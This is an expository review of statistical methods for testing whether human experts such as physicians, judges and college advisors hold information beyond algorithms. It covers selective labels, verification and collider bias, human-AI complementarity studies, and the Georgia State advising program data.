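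A person may also have good reason not to use the information, because someone using a new model on a new task doesn't know exactly how reliable each signal is, as the ideal decision-maker does. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows only that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum covariance with the truth and wants a rule for using them that can't do worse than her own judgment. Such a rule exists if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, it exists only when her own judgment is noisy enough, and the AI good enough, to outweigh the correlation.

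In practice, the errors tend to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable for future events, because an outcome that nobody could foresee makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction. The correlation usually stayed positive when the model was instructed to reason differently from people.

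Explanations can reduce misuse, but they add no information for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, because they are calculated from those. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this fact to interpret two earlier experiments. In the first, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Their unaided judgments had contained little information, so they had plenty of room to improve. But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's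 own judgments, which the researchers could have found out before running the study.

### Training a model to supply what is missing

Highlights need a fixed list of features, but much of what experts know is in free text. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and list the findings that the recommendation does not reflect. They first use a language model to list the findings in past texts, and estimate how each one changes the probability of the outcome once the recommendation is known. For each past case, they select the smallest set of findings that most improves the payoff, and train the model to produce it. They then reward the model in proportion to the complementary value of its findings, with no reward for findings that are not in the text.

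An experiment with 232 people tested the method on content moderation. Participants read conversations between a person and a chatbot and predicted whether most annotators had found them toxic. As a recommendation, they saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. Their accuracy was 49.8% with only the recommendation and 60.9% when they also saw the model's findings. Predictions from a separate model trained to predict the answer directly contained at least as much information, but accuracy was 48.2% when participants saw those predictions.

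The participants could read the conversations that the findings came from, so an ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from the findings. The same was true in a test where a language model predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. The model already had the reviews, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.9% when it got a list of findings drawn from them. In both tests, the method improved the use of information that was already available.

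The method can also miss information. One of two physicians who examined its findings on X-ray reports noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems. It discards findings that are rare in the training texts, so it may be least useful for unusual patients.

### Whether teams beat their better member

Most experiments still find no complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second comparison. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this may be due to other features of those experiments. The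 same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

These averages don't show whether the people lacked useful information or the teams failed to use it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these explanations in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions from eight datasets to online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of questions, the majority answer was right and the model was wrong, so always choosing correctly between the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The best rule Xu and colleagues found for choosing, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%.

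No rule could be expected to reach 78%, because some of the participants' correct answers were lucky guesses. But the model's confidence was also a poor predictor of its errors. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. This raised participants' accuracy by 17 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, which can't make a team more accurate than the model. However, the participants were not experts, and the questions included graduate-level science.

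A person and a language model can do better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a standard ordering algorithm, and some also had advice from a language model that had seen the algorithm's recommendation. People with both kinds of advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 for the better of the two alternatives, people with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm. The p-value of 0.0001 accounts for differences between participants, but they all faced the same three inventory problems, so the result may not carry over to other problems.

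## Missing outcomes, selected cases and hidden common causes

The tests treat recorded outcomes as the true outcomes. But even a decision that has no effect on the patient's outcome can affect what the hospital records and which patients are in the data. A link between decisions and outcomes is evidence of expertise only if the hospital records outcomes equally well for everyone, the selection of cases has not created the link, and nothing except the expert's judgment influences both.

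### Selective labels and verification bias

Outcomes are *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which of them we observe. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. Similarly, banks never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

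Medical researchers call a version of this problem *verification bias*. It arises when physicians use the definitive test for a disease mainly on patients who seem likely to have it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a screening test is positive for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The screening test's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. If physicians order the definitive test for everyone who screens positive but for only one in ten of the others, they will confirm 80 cases that the screening test detected and 2 that it missed. The screening test's sensitivity then appears to be 98%. Its specificity appears to be 47%, because only 81 of the 171 healthy patients with a definitive result had screened negative.

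Pathologists can usually examine only the thyroid nodules that surgeons remove, and *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* names this selection as the most frequent source of bias in studies of these nodules. AI models trained and tested on the removed nodules probably seem to perform better than they would in ordinary practice.

Patients who don't get the definitive test sometimes get a weaker one, which researchers call *differential verification*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of an embolism appeared later. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, using two standards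 can bias the results in either direction.

### A positive result from physicians who know nothing

Suppose every patient in a group has a 40% risk of an adverse outcome, and physicians admit 80% of the group at random. The hospital records every adverse outcome among admitted patients but only 60% of those among patients sent home. It misses the rest because those patients go to another hospital or don't seek help.

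| | Admitted | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Adverse outcomes | 320 | 80 |
| Adverse outcomes on record | 320 | 48 |
| Recorded rate | 40% | 24% |

The correlation between admission and recorded outcomes is 0.13, which would give a p-value below 0.0001 with 1,000 patients. ExpertTest would also tend to reject its null hypothesis, because the admitted patient would have the adverse outcome in 68% of the informative pairs.

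Closer matching would not help, because these patients already have exactly the same risk. The test's false-positive guarantee still holds, because the null hypothesis is false for the *recorded* outcomes, which depend on the decision. More data would only make rejection more certain.

Gaps in the records can also hide real knowledge. Suppose the physicians correctly admit patients with a 40% risk and send home those with a 24% risk, but the hospital now records only 60% of adverse outcomes among the admitted patients and all of them among the others. Both recorded rates are then 24%, so the physicians appear to know nothing. The test uses only the recorded rates, each of which is the true risk multiplied by the share of adverse outcomes that the hospital records.

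### Two standards in the bleeding data

The triage study counts three adverse outcomes: urgent treatment for patients the physicians admitted, readmission for those they sent home, and death within 30 days for both groups. Because the outcomes counted depend on the physicians' decision, this is a form of differential verification.

The two standards can cause errors in opposite directions. Suppose two patients have identical ulcers that would heal without treatment. A physician admits the first and sends the second home to recover. A specialist may treat the first patient's ulcer as a precaution, which counts as an adverse outcome, so the physician appears to have told the two patients apart. Physicians can also look worse than they are, because a patient who goes home, starts to worry and returns for a night of observation counts as an adverse outcome, while a patient who spent the first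 night under observation does not.

Alur and colleagues defend their outcome by arguing that a gastroenterologist usually decides on urgent treatment, so the emergency physicians are not confirming their own forecasts. They add that the data include readmissions, so patients who went home do have recorded outcomes. Both points help, but the gastroenterologist can treat only admitted patients. Readmissions include only patients who came back, and there may be far fewer of them than patients who would have been treated if they had stayed.

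We can estimate how large this gap would have to be to explain the published result. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, the physicians ordered 42 informative pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly. Suppose they knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, and every patient had a 40% chance of an adverse outcome if admitted. We would then expect a 42-to-2 split if only about 8% of patients who would have an adverse outcome in the hospital would also have one recorded if sent home. Allowing for chance, this figure could be as high as 27%.

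So the recording gap could explain the whole result only if nearly three-quarters or more of these patients would have recovered at home or gone elsewhere. That is a very large share, but the data can't rule it out, because they don't show how many of the treated patients would have come back. A hospital could avoid the problem by using an outcome it measures the same way for everyone. Death within 30 days comes closest, but deaths are rare, so a test based on them would have little power.

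### When only some patients get the definitive test

Dropping patients without a recorded outcome can create a link between the expert's rating and the outcome that doesn't exist among all patients. Suppose a triage nurse rates half of all patients as urgent, at random. One patient in five has a raised blood marker. Of the patients with a raised marker, 60% have a disease, compared with 5% of the others. Physicians order the definitive test for every patient who was rated urgent or has a raised marker.

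Among tested patients, 16% of those the nurse rated urgent have the disease, compared with 60% of those she did not, who were tested only because they had a raised marker. If the marker is not among the features, the nurse appears to have valuable information but to use it backwards. Epidemiologists call this *collider bias*, in which two unrelated things that both lead to testing become related among the people tested.

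Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this effect in models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks. Physicians confirm the diagnosis with coronary angiography, an invasive test. Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, but unstable angina may not. A patient with a normal ECG will usually have an angiogram only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among patients who have an angiogram, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with higher risk.

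In one of their simulations, 70% of cases are of a kind the ECG can't detect. The probabilities they chose imply the following risks of disease.

| ECG | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Most normal | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the risks of the tested patients perfectly would rate the most normal ECGs as the most dangerous. Among the untested patients, its area under the curve was 0.38, worse than the 0.50 of a random ranking. Schubert and colleagues weighted the tested patients so that their ECGs resembled those of the untested, but this made no difference. Weights based on the true probability of testing, which took into account the information the model lacked, raised the area to 0.64, but those probabilities are known only in a simulation.

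Schubert and colleagues then trained three models on real patients from an academic hospital's emergency department, using only those who had undergone catheterization. The models predicted which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. In 2,437 visits by catheterized patients, the models' areas under the curve were between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers also applied the models to 65,854 visits in which patients had neither catheterization nor a stress test. For these visits they had to use a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days, and the areas were between 0.38 and 0.48.

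Other models learned specific diagnoses from a Chinese dataset of 18,909 patients who had all undergone angiography. The table shows how well these models predicted major cardiac events among the same untested patients.

| Diagnosis used for training | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation, a typical ECG pattern | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.68 |
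| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.31 |

Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores for unstable angina, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. Major events are an imperfect substitute for the diagnosis, since a missed case may not lead to an event and events can have other causes. But the heart attack models predicted the same events well, so a poor outcome measure can't be the only reason the angina model ranked patients backwards.

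If a model ranks untested patients backwards, a physician could easily add information to it just by reading the same ECGs sensibly. A researcher who found this would learn more about the model's training data than about the physician's expertise.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and two judges each get 100 defendants with the same record. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 20 fail to appear. If neither judge knew anything beyond the record, the failure rates among their released defendants would be equal, apart from chance. Here they are 20% and 25%. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 20 more, then 8 of those 20 failed to appear, or 40%.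 The strict judge was detaining higher-risk people whose records looked the same as everyone else's. (With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference, so a real comparison would need many more cases.)

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same kind of variation to evaluate an algorithm. In this example, the algorithm would detain, on paper, the 20 riskiest of the 80 defendants the lenient judge released. This leaves 60, the number the strict judge released, and the court knows all their outcomes. If fewer than 12 failed to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

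Kleinberg and colleagues took this approach in their study of bail. *Man and machine* (2026) explains that the law required judges in their sample to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which makes it more reasonable to treat detention as a forecast. Even the most lenient judges would detain some defendants, so there are no outcomes for anyone like them. For these defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated several possibilities for how strongly unrecorded information had influenced the decision.

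Random assignment matters because otherwise the lenient judge might get different defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that random assignment makes the choice of judge an *instrumental variable*, which affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This also requires judges to affect outcomes only through the decision to release. A judge who sets different bail amounts might violate this requirement by influencing whether the people she releases come back to court.

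The 40% figure also assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which a similar assumption fails. Judges decide whether people were negligent, and 60% were. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful ones liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall, 59% against 51%, but the main difference between the two is accuracy. If the two bail judges differ in this way, the 40% may be wrong, but the gap between 20% and 25%, if it is not due to chance, would still show that at least one of them knows something beyond the record.

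De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that these comparisons use only the cases on which people disagree. If every physician would admit a certain kind of patient, no comparison can show what would have happened to those patients at home. They suggest treating consistent human decisions as if they were outcomes when there is reason to believe the consistency comes from expertise. This may be a sensible way to train an algorithm, but using it to test for expertise would assume the expertise being tested.

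### Bounds, and assumptions that settle the question in advance

Without decision-makers to compare, an analyst can still calculate limits on a group's failure rate. Suppose judges release 70% of a group and 20% of those released fail to appear. If released, the other 30% might all have failed to appear, or none of them might have, so the failure rate for the whole group is between 14% and 44%. These limits require no assumptions about the judges, but they can never show that the judges know anything, because they always allow for the possibility that the detained defendants had the same 20% risk as those released.

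The analyst can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the risk among detained defendants is between one and three times the risk among those released. The group's failure rate is then between 20% and 32%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops ways to estimate bounds when unrecorded factors affect both decisions and outcomes. Such bounds are useful for evaluating an algorithm, but they can't be used to test whether judges have private information, because an assumption about how much the detained defendants differ is also an assumption about how much private information the judges have.

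Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, allows judges to have private information and tests whether their decisions are consistent with accurate predictions. For example, 40% of released defendants with one kind of record might fail to appear, while comparisons with lenient judges imply that at most 25% of detained defendants with another kind of record would have done so. A judge who predicted accurately and used a single risk threshold could not have made both sets of decisions, whatever private information she had. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied this framework to the New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues had analyzed. A judge who fails this test may still have private information but use it badly.

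Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups when some outcomes are missing. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, they can determine the range of possible trade-offs without assuming anything about which outcomes are missing. In some cases they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

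Estimating the trade-off exactly requires outcomes to be *missing at random*, meaning that, given the features, whether an outcome is observed is independent of its value. If the expert's decision determines which outcomes we observe, this assumption is the same as the null hypothesis, H₀, so an analyst who uses it to fill in missing outcomes has already assumed that the expert adds nothing. Many corrections for verification bias have the same limitation. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 correction methods and classified them partly by whether they make this assumption. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that models fitted to released defendants may be badly biased when judges use unrecorded information.

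Collecting the missing outcomes avoids these assumptions. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which derives bounds on the risk of very large losses, also shows how to rank missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the bounds relative to the cost of collecting it. A hospital could call a random sample of the patients it sent home. In the example with recorded rates of 40% and 24%, it would find that the true rate among these patients was also about 40%, as long as most of them answered.

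### Pooled hospitals, faulty records and proxy outcomes

Even with complete records, something other than the expert's judgment can produce a link between decisions and outcomes. The triage data combine three hospitals, and the nine inputs do not include which hospital a patient visited. Suppose two hospitals each see 100 patients who are identical on all nine inputs. The first hospital's patients have a 50% risk of a bad outcome and it admits 90% of them, while the second's have a 20% risk and it admits 60%. The physicians cannot tell their patients apart, so each hospital chooses whom to admit at random. In the pooled data, 57 of the 150 admitted patients do badly (38%), compared with 13 of the 50 sent home (26%). The physicians appear to have information beyond the nine inputs, but the gap comes entirely from differences between the hospitals.

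In pairs drawn from these pooled data, the admitted patient would have the adverse outcome in 64% of informative pairs. The physicians in the triage study got 95% right. Even if one hospital had a 60% risk and admitted 95% of patients, while another had a 5% risk and admitted 30%, admitting patients at random within each hospital would get only about 90% right. Differences between hospitals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but they may have strengthened it. Researchers could remove their effect by matching only patients from the same hospital. Night shifts could cause the same problem if patients who arrive at night are sicker and physicians are more cautious then.

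What looks like private information may also come from faulty or incomplete data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines judges' explanations for cases that looked alike in the data but ended differently. It identifies three main causes: errors in the data, missing information about crimes outside Harris County, and details that the judges knew but the database lacked, such as the severity of an assault. Only these details resemble what a physician learns at the bedside, and the paper notes that courts could make even those available by recording them consistently.

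The outcome may be a poor measure of what people care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that researchers can rarely measure the ideal outcome. For example, suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, but the police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first district and 30% in the second, so the rearrest rates are 12% and 6%. A judge who rates defendants from the first district as riskier will predict rearrests better than chance, even if she knows nothing about who will commit another crime. If the features don't include the district, the test will find that she has private information. The radiologists in the X-ray study may have benefited similarly, because the reference diagnosis was other radiologists' opinion.

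### When both sides want to pass the test

If a hospital used such a test to decide how much authority to give its physicians, the physicians would have a reason to change their decisions to pass it. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, analyzes this problem mathematically. In each of many rounds, a decision-maker and an adviser each choose an option. An observer sees both choices but only the result of the decision-maker's choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer has to work out which one. Babichenko's main example is a government and its opposition, but a physician and an algorithm could fill the same roles.

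If a decision-maker and an adviser each choose what they think is best, an observer may be unable to tell which of them is better informed. Suppose a safe option is always worth 2 and a risky one is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the risky option is better when its chance of success is above 50%. In a third of rounds, both choose the safe option. In another third, both choose the risky one, which succeeds 80% of the time. In the remaining third, the decision-maker chooses the safe option and the adviser recommends the risky one. In those rounds, the risky option might have had an 80% chance of success, in which case the adviser was better informed, or a 40% chance, in which case the decision-maker was. The records would be the same either way, because the risky option's outcome is not observed when the decision-maker chooses the safe one.

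Identification becomes possible when both parties are trying to win. Babichenko considers *scoring tests*, which score each round based on the two choices and the observed result. The long-run average score determines the winner. When both parties choose at the same time, one such test always identifies the better-informed one. With two options, the decision-maker's score for a round is the value of the result if the choices match and minus that value if they differ. She wins if her average score is zero or above.

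Because the adviser is trying not to match the decision-maker, she has to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on what the options are worth. If they are worth 9 and 1, she has to choose the better option 10% of the time and the worse one 90% to keep her average at zero. She can always find the right probabilities if she knows more than the adviser, but if he knows more, he can exploit her mistakes and push her average below zero.

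However, she now makes bad decisions on purpose. In this example she earns an average of 1.8 per round when she could have earned 9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of what she could have achieved, and she can already guarantee half by tossing a coin.

When one party sees the other's choice first, no scoring test works in general. One exception is when the decision-maker only accepts or rejects a risky project, the value of rejecting is known, and the adviser speaks first. Because only accepted projects have visible results, the decision-maker can then win by accepting projects whenever she knows the adviser is wrong, including bad projects that the adviser recommended. To prove that an algorithm's advice was wrong, a physician might have to send home a patient whom she expects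 to bleed. The exception does not hold if the decision-maker goes first.

These results assume that one party has all the other's information, whereas a physician and an algorithm may each have information the other lacks. They also assume that the observer sees only choices. Babichenko shows that the problem becomes much easier if both parties also forecast the result of the option the decision-maker takes. The observer can then compare their squared errors, and the better-informed party will have the lower error in the long run. A hospital could do this by asking physicians for the probability of an adverse outcome under the decision they have made and using the algorithm to estimate the same probability.

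## When the expert's decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest works for forecasts that don't affect the outcome. Alur and colleagues list this as a limitation, because forecasts often inform decisions that do affect the outcome. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the rain, a college advisor who tells a student to drop a course is trying to change the student's grades.

Suppose 200 students have identical records, and advisors choose 100 of them at random for tutoring. Of the tutored students, 70 pass, compared with 50 of the others. If we treat being chosen for tutoring as a forecast that the student will pass, ExpertTest will very probably reject conditional independence because tutoring works, even though the advisors know nothing about these students beyond the record.

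### Good help can look harmful

Now suppose that half of the 200 students have a problem that the record does not show. Help raises their pass rate from 40% to 60% and makes no difference to the other students, who pass 90% of the time. The advisors are good at spotting the problem.

| | Helped | Of whom pass | Not helped | Of whom pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in difficulty | 90 | 54 | 10 | 4 |
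| Other students | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| All | 100 | 63 | 100 | 85 |

The advisors' help enabled 18 more students to pass. But students who got help passed less often than students who did not (63% against 85%), so anyone with only the records and the outcomes might conclude that the help was harmful.

If better help raised the pass rate of students in difficulty to about 84%, both groups would pass 85% of the time. The test would then find no evidence that the advisors add information, even though they would be just as good at spotting students in difficulty and would help them more.

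The triage study partly avoids this problem because it counts urgent treatment itself as an adverse outcome, so admitting a patient whom treatment then saves is still scored as correct. If the study counted only deaths, that admission would look like a mistake.

### Expertly targeted action

*Discretion in the Loop*, by Kara Schechtman and four colleagues, adapts the test to decisions of this kind. Their model replaces the prediction Ŷ with an action A that may affect the outcome Y. The features X and the private information U may each affect both A and Y.

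They call an action *expertly targeted* if it helps, if the expert chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and if it helps more because of that information. One advisor, for instance, had a student with a health condition that made long walks difficult, and looked for classes that were close together. To state the definition, they write do(A = 1) for setting the action from outside, whatever the expert would have chosen. When A, U and Y are all yes-or-no, an action taken for a student with features x and private information u must meet three conditions:

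1. *Effective:* P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), x, u) > P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), x, u)
2. *Targeted:* P(A = 1 | do(U = u), x) > P(A = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), x)
3. *Heterogeneous:* the gain in condition 1 is larger when U = u than when U = 1 − u.

The help given to the 90 students in difficulty meets all three conditions. It raises their chance of passing by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. Advisors give it to 90% of students in difficulty and 10% of the others, and it doesn't raise the others' chance of passing. The help given to the other 10 students therefore fails the first condition.

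The third condition is strict. If help added 20 points for every student, giving it to struggling students would not count as expertly targeted, because the same number would pass regardless of who got it. A college might still prefer to help those students first out of fairness.

The result also depends on how a researcher describes the action. If advisors recommend a schedule to every student, "recommending a schedule" is not targeted, even if they tailor each one carefully. With more than two possible actions, the researcher must decide what to compare the action with, such as different advice or no meeting. Schechtman and colleagues regard this as a value judgment with several defensible answers.

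### Three explanations for the same data

Suppose 800 students have identical records, and advisors advise 600 of them. Of those 600, 500 succeed, and none of the other 200 do. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

| Explanation | Whom the advisors advise | What the advice does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and effect | All 400 students with a hidden need, and half of the other 400 | Everyone with the need succeeds, as do half of the others who get advice. Nobody succeeds without it |
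| Effect only | Three-quarters of students, at random | Five in six succeed. Nobody succeeds without it |
| Knowledge only | All 500 students who will succeed anyway, and 100 of the other 300 | Nothing |

Only the first model is expertly targeted. Schechtman and colleagues use the first two models to prove that no analysis of X, A and Y alone can establish expertly targeted action. Each combination of action and outcome has the same probability under both models, so a larger sample or closer matching would not tell them apart. That requires other evidence, such as an experiment or the advisors' own account of their reasons.

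### What a dependence between action and outcome does show

When experts use their expertise to target actions, actions and outcomes are normally dependent even once the features are known, so finding no dependence is evidence against such targeting. The exception is when the effect of the help exactly cancels the effect of choosing students at risk, as with the 84% pass rate. Schechtman and colleagues rule out such cancellation with a standard assumption called *causal faithfulness*, and note that exact cancellation is rare.

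Near-cancellation may be more common, and it is just as hard to detect in a small sample. If help raised the pass rate of struggling students to 80%, the totals would be 81 and 85 out of 100, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An advising program designed to bring struggling students level with the rest would produce roughly this result if it succeeded.

If actions and outcomes are dependent, then either the action changes the outcome for some students, or information outside the features influences the advisors' choice of action, or both. The dependence doesn't show that both are true, that they are true of the same students, or that the action helps rather than harms.

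"Information outside the features" also includes more than expertise. If students who intend to stay in college ask for advice about next term's courses, their requests influence the advisors and also predict who will enroll. Schechtman and colleagues call such a request a *nuisance confounder*. They admit that separating nuisance confounders from real expertise takes judgment, and their formal model does not distinguish the two.

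### The Georgia State program

The study uses data from Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a program that gave students a dedicated advisor, regular reviews of their degree plans and computer alerts when they fell behind. Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial with 10,946 students at 11 universities. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports that after six years the program had no significant effect on graduation or *persistence* (staying enrolled) in the full sample, but that at Georgia State University the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher for students in the program than for those outside it.

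Even if the program had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one in four chance of a significant gain at one or more of 11 universities. But Georgia State had developed the program and was the only university to run it for six years, so a real effect there is plausible. Its MAAPS advisors had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number, so the gain may have come from extra time, the alerts, the advisors' judgment or some combination.

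The trial randomly assigned students to the program, but not to particular pieces of advice. Schechtman and colleagues studied only students in the program, so their results have the same limits as those of any other observational study.

The sample, which excluded students with missing data, covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings over four years. Advisors recorded what they did at each meeting by choosing from a list of 20 interventions, such as telling a student to see an instructor or seek career counseling. The main outcomes were a grade point average of at least 3.5 in the same term and enrollment in the next term.

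Their version of the test, ExpertTest\*, swaps interventions between matched students. They matched students within each term on what the university knew when they enrolled, including age, high school grades, test scores and expected family contribution. They used 800 pairs when the outcome was grades and 700 when it was enrollment. Because skilled help can be associated with bad outcomes, they ran every test in both directions, for a total of 40 tests per outcome. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

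### Five significant interventions

Three of the five significant interventions were linked to worse outcomes. The third column gives the share of informative pairs that fit the direction of the link.

| Intervention | Outcome for students who got it | Pairs that fit | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 76 of 121 | 0.040 |
| Warned about progress toward the degree | Lower grades | 63 of 98 | 0.050 |
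| Told to correct their schedule | Lower grades | 55 of 87 | 0.050 |
| Developed or reviewed a degree plan | Higher grades | 70 of 111 | 0.040 |
| Given a recommended schedule | More likely to enroll next term | 24 of 32 | 0.040 |

The evidence is much weaker than in the triage study, where physicians ordered about 95% of informative pairs correctly. The advisors ordered about 63% correctly for grades and 75% for enrollment. The p-values also depend on how the procedure treats ties. If we use strict sign tests on the same counts, which give the advisors no credit for ties, none of the five results would be significant. The corrected p-values would be between just over 0.05 and 0.08 for grades and about 0.14 for enrollment.

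The true p-values are probably higher still. The features are fixed at enrollment, so the procedure can match the same two students term after term. If one of them has low grades and misses appointments throughout college, the test may count one observation several times. Some matches were also rough. The features ranged from 0 to 1, and some pairs were up to 0.49 apart, equivalent to a gap of about half the full range in high school grades.

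Schechtman and colleagues repeated the tests in several ways. When they left out students of one advisor, who had only ever recorded 10 of the 20 interventions, the p-value for recommended schedules rose to 0.16. For grades, all 40 published p-values are the same to six decimal places with and without that advisor's students. This suggests a copying error, because a randomized procedure is very unlikely to give identical results on different data. When they added students whose transfer status was unknown, degree warnings and schedule corrections were no longer significant. The link between lower grades and being told to schedule an appointment was significant in every version, including those with different grade thresholds.

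No first-year intervention was significantly related to persistence or graduation after four years.

### What the advisors could see and the features could not

ExpertTest\* covers every algorithm that uses the chosen features, but those features describe students as they were at enrollment. They don't include last term's grades, credits earned since enrolling or current major, all of which the university records. An advisor who warned every student with poor grades last term could pass the test using only information that was also available to an algorithm.

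The same is true of an advisor who simply followed the program's alerts. Schechtman and colleagues had no record of the risk scores that advisors saw. If those scores used current grades, such an advisor could appear to have information beyond the algorithm, even though that information came from the scores.

The tests also have a timing problem because they compare advice with grades from the same term. One note describes a student who wanted to drop economics after getting 40% on the first exam. The advisor had information that was missing from the enrollment record, but some of it was already part of the outcome, the student's grade.

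### Where the two-thirds estimate comes from

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisors' interventions were potentially expertly targeted. The five significant types account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions.

This figure is best read as an upper estimate for those five types, because it counts every use of an intervention type whose overall result was significant. For example, students told to schedule an appointment had the lower grades in 76 informative pairs and the higher grades in 45. The tendency is modest, and many of the 1,035 uses may have had nothing to do with private information. A significant result also isn't enough to show that experts targeted their interventions, even on average.

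The estimate also depends heavily on two of the five intervention types, degree plans (1,810 uses) and recommended schedules (1,601), which make up 74% of all interventions and have the weakest evidence of targeting. The test could have missed targeting in the rare types because they had few informative pairs, but those types would add little to the total.

### What the advisors' notes add

Advisors also wrote comments on some meetings, and Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of these comments. They show that advisors learned things no enrollment record would contain, such as that one student had no permanent place to live and another had no books. Two students wanted to put off a math course. One was uncomfortable in the course and planned to take it in the summer, and the advisor agreed. The other said only that they needed a break, and the advisor urged them to take it in the fall to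 stay on track.

For the three interventions linked to lower grades, the reasons in the notes were mostly signs of trouble, such as a heavy course load or a missed meeting. This makes it more likely that advisors were choosing students at risk than that their advice was doing harm, though it doesn't show that the advice helped.

Much of the information in the notes could also be available to an algorithm. Of the 166 reasons advisors gave for telling students to schedule an appointment, 109 were low engagement, usually a missed appointment or none on the calendar, and 12 were that the student had not registered for classes. A university's computers could easily hold appointment and registration records.

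The notes give little support for the other two interventions. Advisors reviewed degree plans in 2,384 meetings but noted a reason in only six. They gave a reason for recommending a schedule in 243 comments, always that the student had asked to discuss it. Students who plan to return have more reason to ask which courses to take, so the link with enrollment could appear even if the advice had no effect and the advisors had no insight. Advisors tailored at least 81 schedules, but the test compared students who got a recommendation with students who didn't, so it can't show whether tailored schedules worked better than standard ones.

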